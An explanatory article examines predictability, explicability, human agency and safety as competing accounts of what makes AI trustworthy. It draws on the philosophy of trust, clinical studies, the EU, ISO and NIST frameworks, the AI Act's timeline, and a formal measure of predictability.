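# Predictability, explicability, human agency and safety as conceptions of AI trustworthiness

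## What does it mean to say that an AI system deserves trust?

"Trustworthy AI" is artificial intelligence that people have good reason to trust. Researchers and companies aim to build it, and official bodies such as the European Commission publish lists of requirements for it. Writers disagree about what gives people good reason to trust a system, but four answers are common: predictability, explicability, human agency and safety. A system is predictable if people can anticipate the outcomes that matter, such as success or harm, before it acts. It is explicable if people can understand how it works and who is responsible for the way it works. It preserves human agency if the people around it can still form their own judgements and make their own decisions. It is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm.

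All of these are claims about what makes trust in a system warranted. Judging them requires knowing what trust is, and most philosophical work on that question is about trust between people.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from reliance, and many later writers start from that distinction. People can go on relying on others after they have stopped trusting them. If someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may no longer trust their fellow shoppers but still shop there, relying on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. Baier's other example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but they would have had no ground for feeling betrayed, because they had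 counted on his habits and not on any goodwill towards them.

The neighbours showed reliance. To rely on something, whether a person, a bus or an alarm clock, is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Richard Holton's view that relying on something to happen only requires planning on it, which one can do while having doubts.

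Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, and philosophers usually analyse it as reliance plus an "extra factor". *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) explains this factor using the example of a physician. Patients rely on her competence because she went to medical school and can apply what she learned. Patients who trust her also expect her to act in their interest, and can fairly feel betrayed if she doesn't. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the extra factor is. Baier thought it was goodwill. Critics answer that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Russell Hardin thought it was self-interest, in that the trusted person wants the relationship to last and so takes the other's interests into account. But an employer might treat the women on his staff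 well only because he likes to daydream about them, which would make him reliable but hardly trustworthy. Katherine Hawley based her account on commitments instead of motives. Goodwill, self-interest and commitments are all hard to find in a machine, and some philosophers conclude that people can only rely on AI, not trust it.

Trust also requires that something is at stake and that the outcome is uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody would need to trust a person who was guaranteed to do what they were relied on to do. For the same reason, past a certain point, the more one checks and constrains another person, the less one trusts them. Baier's first approximation was that trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People accept this vulnerability because they cannot look after everything they value alone, and anyone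 well placed to look after their health or their children is also well placed to harm them. Baier therefore described trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has some discretion in caring for C, within limits that normal people can recognize. For example, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded those limits, even if he meant well.

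The third place, what the system is trusted with, matters for AI because the question "is this system trustworthy?" is incomplete without it. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked 57 clinicians, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments, whether they would trust AI recommendations. For stable ward patients, 75% said they would, compared with 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the clinicians' trust evidently depended on what they would be trusting the AI with.

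### Deserving trust and receiving it

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trusted party that make trust in it warranted, and a party can have those properties without anyone noticing. Writers on AI sometimes conflate trustworthiness with trust. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite a definition of trustworthiness as the confidence that a model will act as intended, and observe that this fittingly describes trust. The user has this confidence, but whatever might justify it lies in the system or in the organisation that built and runs it.

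Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of how trustworthy something is, and that judgement can be badly wrong. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Durán and Pozzi suggest that her patients very likely took her for a competent professional because they did not know she was unqualified. Users of AI are often in the same position. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers may be able to build a safe and reliable system but cannot program trust into it, because people infer how trustworthy it is from whatever cues they have.

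People can trust AI advice more than it deserves. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 health professionals, most of them registered nurses, each reviewed 21 fictional patient cases. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and in 11 of them the researchers had deliberately made the recommendation wrong. Participants learned after each case whether the advice had been correct, so they had ample chance to judge how reliable the system was. Overall they still accepted about two thirds of the recommendations, though more than half were wrong. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but accepted half of them (374 of 748). The participants came from a paid online panel and nobody checked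 their credentials, so the exact rate may not hold on a real ward.

Dermatologists in Germany made the opposite mistake and relied too little on an AI's advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the AI was about 80% accurate. The dermatologists got about 63% right alone, and seeing the advice raised that by roughly one percentage point. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have got 79% right. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time. Their reluctance to switch also had a benefit, since they kept 86% of their correct answers when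 the AI was wrong.

Both experiments record what people did with advice, which is indirect evidence of what they thought of the adviser. Still, they show that neither acceptance nor rejection by users proves much about a system. Everett and colleagues conclude that it is more important for AI to be trustworthy than to be trusted. It is hard to check how closely trust matches trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, found that researchers still don't know what a successful match would look like in concrete, measurable terms. Predictability, explicability, human agency and safety are proposals about what makes a system trustworthy, which it could be even if its users shun it.

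### Four questions about a hospital system

Imagine a hospital with more very sick patients than intensive-care beds. An AI system reads the records of everyone on the wards (pulse, blood tests, medication and so on) and recommends which patients should go to intensive care. Real tools come close to this. One model for children, called pCART, predicts transfers from the ward to intensive care up to 12 hours ahead, as *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* describes. Someone deciding whether the imagined system deserves trust could ask:

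- Can staff foresee when it will be wrong? (predictability)
- Can it be explained, and who answers for it? (explicability)
- Who decides? (human agency)
- Will it harm patients? (safety)

Clinicians, as well as philosophers, would ask whether an AI system deserves trust. *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist* suggests that intensive-care clinicians check whether an AI intervention is safe for the patient they are treating, and whether they can explain or override the recommendation. A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

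Hospital staff may be able to foresee an AI system's errors without being able to explain or prevent them. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a hypothetical 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. An AI system rates her as low risk for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so senior doctors see other patients first. Several hours later she is in septic shock. She had been taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and the system relied heavily on a fast heartbeat as a sign of sepsis. If staff then learned that the system underrates the risk for patients on beta-blockers, they could foresee that error. They still could not say why the system discounted the woman's confusion, and in the example the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works. Knowing about the error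 also would not help the next patient if nobody on the night shift had the authority to act on it.

A system that everyone can explain may still be a bad one. The designers of pCART trained it to predict any transfer to intensive care, whether or not the child's condition then got worse. Its predictions therefore reflected clinicians' judgement, how full the unit was and how many staff were on duty, as well as medical need. Suppose the imagined hospital's system had learned from similar records, its rules fitted on a single page, and a named doctor was responsible for them. The explanation for a patient's low score might then be that in past winters similar patients stayed on the ward because the unit was full. Staff would understand the system, but it would still recommend keeping patients on the ward when they needed intensive care.

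Leaving a decision to a doctor does not make it a good decision. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with the help of suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, even though the radiologists always made the final decision. The researchers had simulated the AI, so the figures show how radiologists reacted to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs. Radiologists who are so easily swayed may not have formed a judgement of their own, and if they haven't, making the final decision is not enough for human agency either.

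Even a safe AI system may not be predictable or explicable, or leave decisions to people. Evidence of safety is thin in intensive care, where *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* finds no definitive proof that such systems improve survival, however well they predict. If a careful trial did show fewer deaths with the system than without it, staff may still have no idea which of its recommendations are bad. A family may get no reason why their father stayed on the ward, and the doctors may have stopped deciding anything. A lower death count also doesn't show who bears the risk when beds are scarce and giving one patient a place makes another wait. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* raises this as a problem of fairness for any system that acts across several patients at once. Calling the system safe therefore involves a judgment about whose risk is acceptable.

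Each question needs its own evidence, but in practice they are related. A doctor who knows when the system makes mistakes can more easily overrule it, and an explanation may expose a danger before it hurts anyone.

### How the four answers could compete

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital a replacement system that makes fewer fatal errors than the old one, but nobody can follow how it works. People who disagree about whether it is more or less trustworthy may be disagreeing about quite different things.

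The dispute might be about definitions. Someone who defines trustworthiness as safety will call the new system more trustworthy, and will care about explanations only to the extent that they help find hazards. Someone who defines it as explicability will say the hospital has bought a safer but less trustworthy system. No clinical trial could settle this, because both already agree about what the system does.

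Or they might agree that safety and explicability both matter but disagree about how many avoided deaths would justify giving up the explanation. The answer could also depend on the task. A hospital might accept an opaque system for scheduling appointments but refuse one for allocating beds.

The four may also be parts of one thing. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Banu argues that trustworthiness between people consists of competence, predictability and responsiveness to the person who trusts, each of which is necessary and which together are enough. If the four answers about AI fitted together in that way, the replacement system would fail outright because it lacks an explanation, however many lives it saved. Many people will find that too strict. They could say that a system needs only enough of each part, but then someone has to decide how much is enough, which reopens the argument about priorities.

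## How do guidelines and standards divide trustworthiness into parts?

Official bodies have mostly treated trustworthiness as having several parts, and have published lists of them. All four notions appear in these lists, but seldom at the same level. A basic principle in one document can be a sub-heading in another, and predictability rarely has a heading.

### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by its High-Level Expert Group on AI, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system complies with the laws that apply to it, and an ethical one respects ethical principles and values. A robust system works soundly both technically and in its social setting, which matters because even a well-meant system can do harm by accident. A system needs all three qualities, though the guidelines offer guidance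 only on ethics and robustness.

The experts then gave two further lists. They began with four principles, which they based on fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. From these they derived seven requirements that developers and users of AI should put into practice:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- transparency
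- accountability
- privacy and the proper handling of data
- fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment

Explicability is therefore a principle of the same rank as preventing harm, but no requirement is named after it. Under this principle, people must be able to understand a system. The transparency requirement covers most of this, and includes keeping records of how the system reached a decision, explaining the decision, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI. The principle also means that somebody must answer for the system, which falls largely under the accountability requirement.

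Human agency and safety are requirements. Human agency comes from the principle of autonomy, and safety from the prevention of harm. Human agency shares a heading with oversight, and safety with technical robustness.

The experts do not list predictability as a principle or a requirement. They come closest to it in the details of technical robustness, where they ask for systems that reliably behave as intended, give reproducible results and minimise unexpected harm. If a system cannot avoid occasional errors, it should be able to indicate how likely they are. This is close to predictability in the strict sense, because accurate error rates let people anticipate failures the system cannot prevent.

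The word "predictability" appears in the glossary's definition of trust, which the experts borrowed from earlier literature. It defines trust as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on that party in a risky situation, or both. So the glossary treats predictability as something a trusting person believes about another party, while the requirements treat it as a matter of good engineering. Benevolence and integrity have no requirement of their own, perhaps because it is hard to say what a developer would build to satisfy one.

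The experts acknowledge in their glossary that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and they extend the concept of trust to the people and processes behind an AI system. But *Keep Trusting* reports that one of the group's own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he argued, only humans can be trustworthy.

The guidelines give the seven requirements equal importance, but the experts expected conflicts between them, as in predictive policing, which may reduce crime but involves surveillance that restricts people's liberty. They offered no fixed solution. They said developers should acknowledge each trade-off openly and assess the risk it poses to ethical principles, and should not go ahead with the system in that form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. A hospital choosing between an explainable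 system and an opaque one that makes fewer fatal errors would learn from the guidelines how to document its decision, but not which system to buy.

### The ISO and NIST definitions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness more abstractly in their 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The definition covers products, services, data and organisations as well as AI. According to a note to the definition, the characteristics that matter depend on the context and may include accountability, controllability, reliability, safety and transparency.

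This definition does not specify which expectations people ought to have. If a hospital expects only that its system will produce a score within a second, a fast system that gives bad advice could verifiably meet that expectation. The definition also does not separate trust from reliance, since Kant's regular walks verifiably met his neighbours' expectations even though they merely relied on him.

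The vocabulary is more informative about single characteristics. It defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment, and reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The note does not include predictability among its characteristics, and reliability cannot stand in for it. A sepsis alarm that fails for every patient on beta-blockers is unreliable for those patients even if staff can foresee the failure.

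The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) borrowed several of these definitions for its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations. NIST's trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Unlike the European experts, NIST gave its list some structure. Validity and reliability are necessary for trustworthiness and form the base for the other characteristics, while accountability and transparency relate to all the others. NIST also separated three ideas that the word "explicability" combines. Transparency is about what happened in the system, explainability is about how the system reached a decision, and interpretability is about why it reached that decision and what the output means for the user.

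NIST's list has no heading for human agency. Autonomy comes up under privacy, and human intervention under safety, as a way to shut down or modify a system that strays from its intended behaviour. Elsewhere, the framework calls for organisations to define and document how people will oversee their systems. For NIST, then, human control is mainly a safeguard, whereas the European experts also regarded it as something owed to people. The difference would matter if a system became so good that doctors' interventions only made its results worse. Under NIST's list, removing the doctors would take away a safeguard that no longer worked, but under the European list the hospital would still have to show that people could make their own informed decisions.

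NIST said that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which seems similar to Banu's view that every component is necessary. But it added that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting and that organisations usually have to make trade-offs. The two statements are consistent only if the weakest characteristic means the weakest of those that matter in a given setting, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

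European and American officials have tried to bring their vocabularies closer. For NIST's *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, experts from both sides selected terms that were essential to a risk-based approach and would help the EU and US cooperate. They looked first to existing definitions in academic literature and policy documents. A shared glossary can prevent misunderstandings, but regulators who agree on what "safety" and "transparency" mean can still weigh them differently.

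### From guidelines to law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned parts of the 2019 list into legal duties. Its stated aims include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI". To show why such a law is needed, the European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives the example that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether it unfairly treated someone applying for a job or a public benefit.

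The preamble to the Act repeats the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines but calls them non-binding principles. It defines human agency and oversight as AI serving people, respecting their dignity and autonomy, and functioning in a way that humans can appropriately control. The list leaves out the guidelines' four principles, so explicability is no longer a separate principle and is covered mainly under transparency.

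The binding rules depend on risk. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. It requires some other systems to be identified as AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. A system can count as high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I lists these laws). It can also be high-risk because of its use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III).

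Most of the 2019 requirements have a counterpart among the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, govern their data, keep records, give the organisations using the system enough information to interpret its output, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. Predictability again has no article of its own, but the Act partly covers it by requiring the instructions for use to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy or create risks. In the hospital example, a vendor who knew about the beta-blocker problem would have to disclose it. The Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

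| Notion | 2019 guidelines | ISO/IEC TS 5723 | NIST framework | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Part of robustness; also in the glossary's definition of trust | Closest term is reliability | Closest term is "valid and reliable" | Instructions must cover foreseeable circumstances that affect performance |
| Explicability | Principle, carried out mainly through transparency and accountability | Transparency, accountability | Two characteristics: "accountable and transparent", "explainable and interpretable" | Records, and information for the organisations using the system |
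| Human agency | Requirement, with oversight | Closest term is controllability | No characteristic of its own | Human oversight |
| Safety | Requirement, with robustness | Safety | "Safe" | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and security |

Most of what the last column describes does not apply yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed both. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A hospital triage system might fall under either annex, because Annex III names tools for triaging emergency patients and some medical software counts as a regulated product under Annex I.

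Of the chapter on high-risk systems, only one section already applies, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. It concerns the bodies that will check whether systems conform, so it places no duty of explanation or oversight on the systems themselves. The parts of the Act that do apply in December 2026 are mainly these:

- eight of the nine bans, since February 2025, and the ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026
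- duties for providers of general-purpose models, since August 2025
- transparency rules, such as those on AI-generated content, since August 2026

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were unfinished. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission requested such standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on how providers manage quality within their organisations, appeared only in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the delay, acknowledged that late standards and slow preparations in member states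 had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The delay also shows how much work remains after everyone has agreed on a list. "Robust" and "transparent" have been on the European list since 2019, but companies still lack most of the official specifications they need to judge whether a high-risk system is robust or transparent enough.

Under the same regulation, providers and users of AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so a feature meant solely for convenience or efficiency does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. The legislators presented both changes as clarifications and simplifications that keep the level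 of protection. But the first change weakens a duty that supported human agency, since people who don't understand a system are less able to overrule it.

### Has trustworthiness become a word for everything good?

The European list is one of many. Reinhardt (*Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, 2022) examined how guidelines from governments, companies and research institutions use the words "trust" and "trustworthiness". She combined the samples of five earlier overviews and added documents they had missed, which gave more than 120 texts, or roughly 100 without duplicates. She wanted to see what the guidelines linked trustworthiness to, so she did not begin with a definition of it.

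The guidelines linked trustworthiness to transparency, reliability, safety, accountability, fairness, privacy, human rights, compliance with the law, economic growth and the environment. No single principle was tied to it throughout. Reinhardt published no tally, but the number of documents she cites for each link is a rough guide to how common it was. She cites 26 for transparency, 11 for safety and security, 10 for explainability, two for human oversight and one for predictability. For human agency, she cites only the European guidelines themselves. These citations may be examples rather than complete lists, so the counts, especially the small ones, could be too low. Even so, predictability and human agency seem to have had little place in the guidelines of the time, at least under those names.

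Reinhardt concludes that trustworthiness has become an umbrella term for whatever people consider good, and risks becoming a buzzword that researchers cannot use. She also objects that the guidelines rarely discuss conflicts between the principles they list. For example, the same information cannot be both fully transparent and fully private.

Her survey does not adequately support part of this charge. If a hundred organisations each published a short, coherent list, and the lists differed, the combined list would be long and messy because the organisations disagreed, not because any one of them had overloaded the word. The charge is stronger against single documents, including the European guidelines. A system's energy use is a serious matter, but it is hard to see how it gives a patient more or less reason to trust the system's advice about intensive care. Defenders could reply that "trustworthy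 AI" names a policy programme and was never meant as an analysis of trust. That would answer the complaint about length, but readers could then no longer learn from the list what makes trust in a system warranted.

The complaint about conflicts applies less to the European guidelines, which discuss trade-offs and give an example. NIST did the same in 2023, after Reinhardt's review. But neither document gives a method for deciding which consideration should take priority.

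Reinhardt also found that most guidelines value trust as a means to an end. The Australian government's framework, for example, held that the country would gain AI's benefits only if citizens trusted it. The guidelines generally present trust as something to build, increase or maintain, and only a few warn against trusting too much. This is strange if, as many philosophers think, people need trust only where they are uncertain and vulnerable. On one sociological account that Reinhardt discusses, transparency reduces the need for trust, because someone who fully understands how a system works can know what it will do. Transparency, which some guidelines recommend for building trust, may instead let people manage with less of it.

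### What researchers mean by the word

Academic work is not much more unified. For *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra and colleagues collected articles containing the word "trustworthiness" from the two conferences on AI ethics and fairness. They screened 235 articles published since 2018 and analysed the 43 that did more than mention the idea in passing. In these they found seven themes:

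- transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness
- benchmarks, audits and compliance
- users' tendency to see AI as human-like
- ethics, including fairness and respect for what users intend
- wider effects on society, including regulation and accountability for harm
- justified reliance on a system that is reliable and technically robust
- established definitions, such as those of NIST and ISO, and older models of trust from research on organisations and automation

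Human agency has no theme of its own, although one paper under the transparency theme combines it with human oversight. Predictability is named only under the last theme, where one paper adds it to a well-known model that explains trustworthiness in terms of ability, benevolence and integrity.

Using the ISO vocabulary, the reviewers also counted how many of the 43 papers mentioned each dimension of trustworthiness. Transparency was the most common, with 21 papers. Accountability and explainability followed with 12, while 5 mentioned controllability and 3 each mentioned safety and reliability.

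These results depend partly on which papers were sampled and what was counted, so they don't rank the dimensions by importance. One of the two conferences has transparency and accountability in its name, so it was likely to include papers on those subjects. Safety researchers often publish elsewhere, and the sample excluded any paper on preventing dangerous failures that didn't use the word "trustworthiness". When Mehrotra and colleagues counted how often words occurred in the full texts, instead of how many papers mentioned each dimension, quality and accuracy stood out alongside transparency.

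Counts of guidelines are also weaker evidence than they appear because the documents are not independent. Organisations borrow from one another, so ten guidelines that name transparency may reflect one influential source and nine copies. Reinhardt's sample also leans towards texts in English, and some documents had disappeared from the web before she could include them. Such counts are good evidence of how a community uses a word and what it neglects. For example, the 2025 review found that 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly check whether their account or measure of trustworthiness was sound. But a count cannot show that a frequently named property gives anyone a reason to trust a system.

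The review's most useful finding for the dispute between the four notions is a tension between two of its themes, transparency and reliability. Some researchers think that a system earns trust mainly because people can understand it. Others think that demonstrated reliability is enough, even if nobody can see how the system works. The reviewers list ten papers under transparency and three under reliability, but the division is not clear-cut. One of the ten, by Ferrario and Loi, would fit at least as well under reliability, since the reviewers associate it with computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of a reliable process can justify an output without anyone looking inside the system.

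## Can we foresee what the system will do?

Official lists of what makes AI trustworthy seldom give predictability a heading, but some researchers would put it first. They want to know what will happen if a particular system is used in a particular setting. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that predictability should take priority over performance. When a robot fails to deliver a parcel, to use one of their examples, they think it matters more whether anyone could have anticipated the failure than whether someone can explain it afterwards. Staff at the imagined hospital might agree, since it helps them more to know which patients the triage system will misjudge tonight than why it misjudged one last night.

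### Exact behaviour, outcomes and the progress of the field

People can try to predict exactly what a system will do, whether using it will turn out well, or how AI as a whole will develop. Someone who can predict one of these may not be able to predict the others.

Chess shows how outcomes can be easier to predict than behaviour. A novice playing a grandmaster cannot say what his next move will be. If she always could, she would be as strong as he is, because she could play those moves herself. But she can be almost sure that she will lose, since even a player rated only 400 points above an opponent on the standard Elo scale should score about 91% against them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who doubted that authors could realistically portray characters much more intelligent than themselves. Observers become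 more confident about what an agent will achieve as it becomes more capable, even though its actions become harder to predict.

People can be sure of the result only if they know what the agent is trying to achieve. A chess novice playing a grandmaster expects to lose because she assumes he wants to win. If he has decided to let her win to encourage her, his skill will help him do so, and her prediction will be wrong. Similarly, greater ability is no reason for confidence in an AI system if people have misunderstood its aims.

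Behaviour can also be easier to predict than outcomes. If a program labels every mole benign, anyone can predict its next answer, but to predict when the answer will be wrong, they would have to work out which moles are malignant, which was the program's job. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses a classifier of this kind to show that a simple system's mistakes can be hard to foresee.

Most users care more about foreseeing the effects of a system's output than the output itself. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may want to be surprised by the wording, but would still like to know beforehand whether the speech will offend people or sell the product.

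Researchers have found that a language model's average error in predicting text falls predictably as its developers add computing power, data and parameters. A company can use these "scaling laws" to estimate how good a model will be before paying to train it, but a doctor could not use them to predict whether the finished model is about to give bad advice about a particular patient.

### Predictable failure

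As the sepsis alarm example showed, an unreliable system can still fail predictably. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes reliability from predictability, in a glossary based on an expert panel's concerns.

Later language models were more reliable at arithmetic than early ones, but their failures were harder to foresee. According to *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183. Users knew this, so nobody used the models for addition. A few generations later, models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people had reason to start treating them as calculators. Those users could then be surprised when a model got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but answered "3913 + 92 =" correctly.

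### A second model that predicts the first

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this idea into a formal definition. It uses "validity" for any measurable outcome that people care about, such as a correct answer, a safe journey or the number of working hours saved. The system has to do its task, and a predictor has to estimate how well it will do. The predictor might be a person, the system itself, or a separate model trained on records of past successes and failures. It doesn't have to solve the task or predict the system's answer. It can also use information that the system lacks, such as how other systems fared on similar tasks.

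In the simplest case, where the system remembers nothing between uses, the definition of unpredictability is:

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the task, s the system and u the user. V is the outcome, p̂ is a predictor that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and v is what actually happens. S is a penalty for bad predictions. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. E means the average over all the situations in which people use the system. The minimum ranges over all the predictors that someone could build within given limits on data, computing power and other resources. Q is therefore how wrong the best predictor within those limits will be on average.

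Q can stay above zero even with an unlimited budget, because some outcomes depend on chance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best prediction is always a 0.7 chance of heads, which still gives an average penalty of 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

The definition also makes predictability depend partly on who is predicting. A hospital that has logged thousands of past recommendations may find a pattern in the triage system's errors, while another hospital with the same software and no logs finds none. The software is then more predictable in the first hospital than in the second. This is awkward for anyone who equates predictability with trustworthiness, because trustworthiness is supposed to belong to the trusted party.

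### Six cars with the same score

The paper illustrates the definition with six AI systems, A to F, that drive cars. All six have an average performance of 62.5%, but they fail under different conditions. A's results depend on how winding the road is, and B's on how foggy it is. For C and D, a simple predictor needs data on both bends and fog. E and F fail in very irregular patterns, or perhaps in no pattern at all, so simple predictors are little help.

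A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Bends and fog are each scored from 0 to 3, and each car makes 100 trips under each of the 16 combinations. Each car completes 1,000 of its 1,600 trips safely.

- Car A always succeeds on the two straightest kinds of road, succeeds half the time on winding roads (score 2), and always fails on very winding ones (score 3).
- Car C succeeds whenever its scores for bends and fog add up to 3 or less, and otherwise fails.
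- Car E succeeds 62.5% of the time whatever the road and the weather.

Now suppose the owners adopt the rule "don't drive on very winding roads", which rules out 400 trips.

| Car | Success rate without the rule | Success rate with the rule | Successful trips given up | Brier score of the best predictor that knows only the bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 83% | 0 | 0.06 |
| C | 62.5% | 75% | 100 | 0.16 |
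| E | 62.5% | 62.5% | 250 | 0.23 |

The rule spares A's passengers 400 failures without excluding any successful trips. A stricter rule that also excluded winding roads would leave A with 800 trips, all successful, but would give up 200 good ones. For E, both rules reduce the number of trips, but the remaining ones are as risky as before. C's owners need a better predictor. If they also account for fog, they can identify every trip that will fail, and the Brier score drops to zero.

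An average of 62.5% shows none of this. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concludes that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is better. It uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which people can count on a system. Car A has a useful envelope, and car E may have one that nobody has discovered. For example, E might fail whenever the sun is low, in which case a predictor that knew the time of day might be able to anticipate its failures.

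### Trading performance for predictability

Q would be zero both for a car that crashed on every trip and for one that never crashed, because both are perfectly predictable. The paper therefore recommends looking for systems that combine high validity with low unpredictability, rather than minimising Q alone, and accepting that beyond some point improving one may worsen the other. For instance, in a competition for AI agents on tasks adapted from animal cognition tests, an entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, so someone who valued predictability enough might choose Juohmaru.

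Another option is to keep the system and reject the tasks at which it will probably fail. In a 2022 experiment, Zhou and colleagues had versions of the language model GPT-3 tidy up data, and trained a small separate model to predict when they would succeed. Rejecting every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55% across all tasks to 69% among those that remained. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor, but getting it meant running GPT-3 on every task, including those it would probably fail.

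A rule like this works well when someone else can do the rejected tasks, or when they can be left undone. An analyst can tidy a table by hand, and a tourist can put off a drive into the mountains. An intensive-care unit can't postpone treating its patients, so knowing that a triage system assesses some of them badly helps only if a doctor has time to assess those patients instead.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, go further and say that a system with foreseeable failures is better than one with rare but unpredictable failures. This is too strong as a general rule. If a seventh car failed at random on one trip in 10,000, most passengers would choose it over car A, even though nobody could predict when it would fail.

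By the formal definition, that seventh car is also more predictable than A. A predictor that always gave it a 99.99% chance of success would have a Brier score of about 0.0001, against A's 0.06. The Brier score measures how accurate predictions of success are overall, and it is easy to predict success accurately for a system that almost always succeeds, so the score doesn't fully separate predictability from reliability. Researchers need another measure to find out whether anyone can tell the good trips from the bad ones.

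### Do trust, liability, control, alignment and safety depend on predictability?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* claims that predictability is a precondition for all five. If so, predictability would be more fundamental than the other conceptions of trustworthiness. The claim is more plausible for some of the five than for others, and it depends largely on whether a system must be predictable to have these properties or only for us to know in advance that it has them. For example, a new bridge may be safe before any engineer has checked it, but it would be irresponsible to open it without that check.

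The safety argument is that people should deploy a system only where they can predict that it will be safe, which means estimating the probability of harm and refusing to operate the system when that probability is too high. This is hard to dispute, partly because the paper defines predictability so broadly. If any advance knowledge about outcomes counts, then a decision that something is safe enough to use must rest on predictability. That knowledge need not include when the system will fail. The makers of a toy robot may not know when it will fall over but still know that it is too light to hurt anyone.

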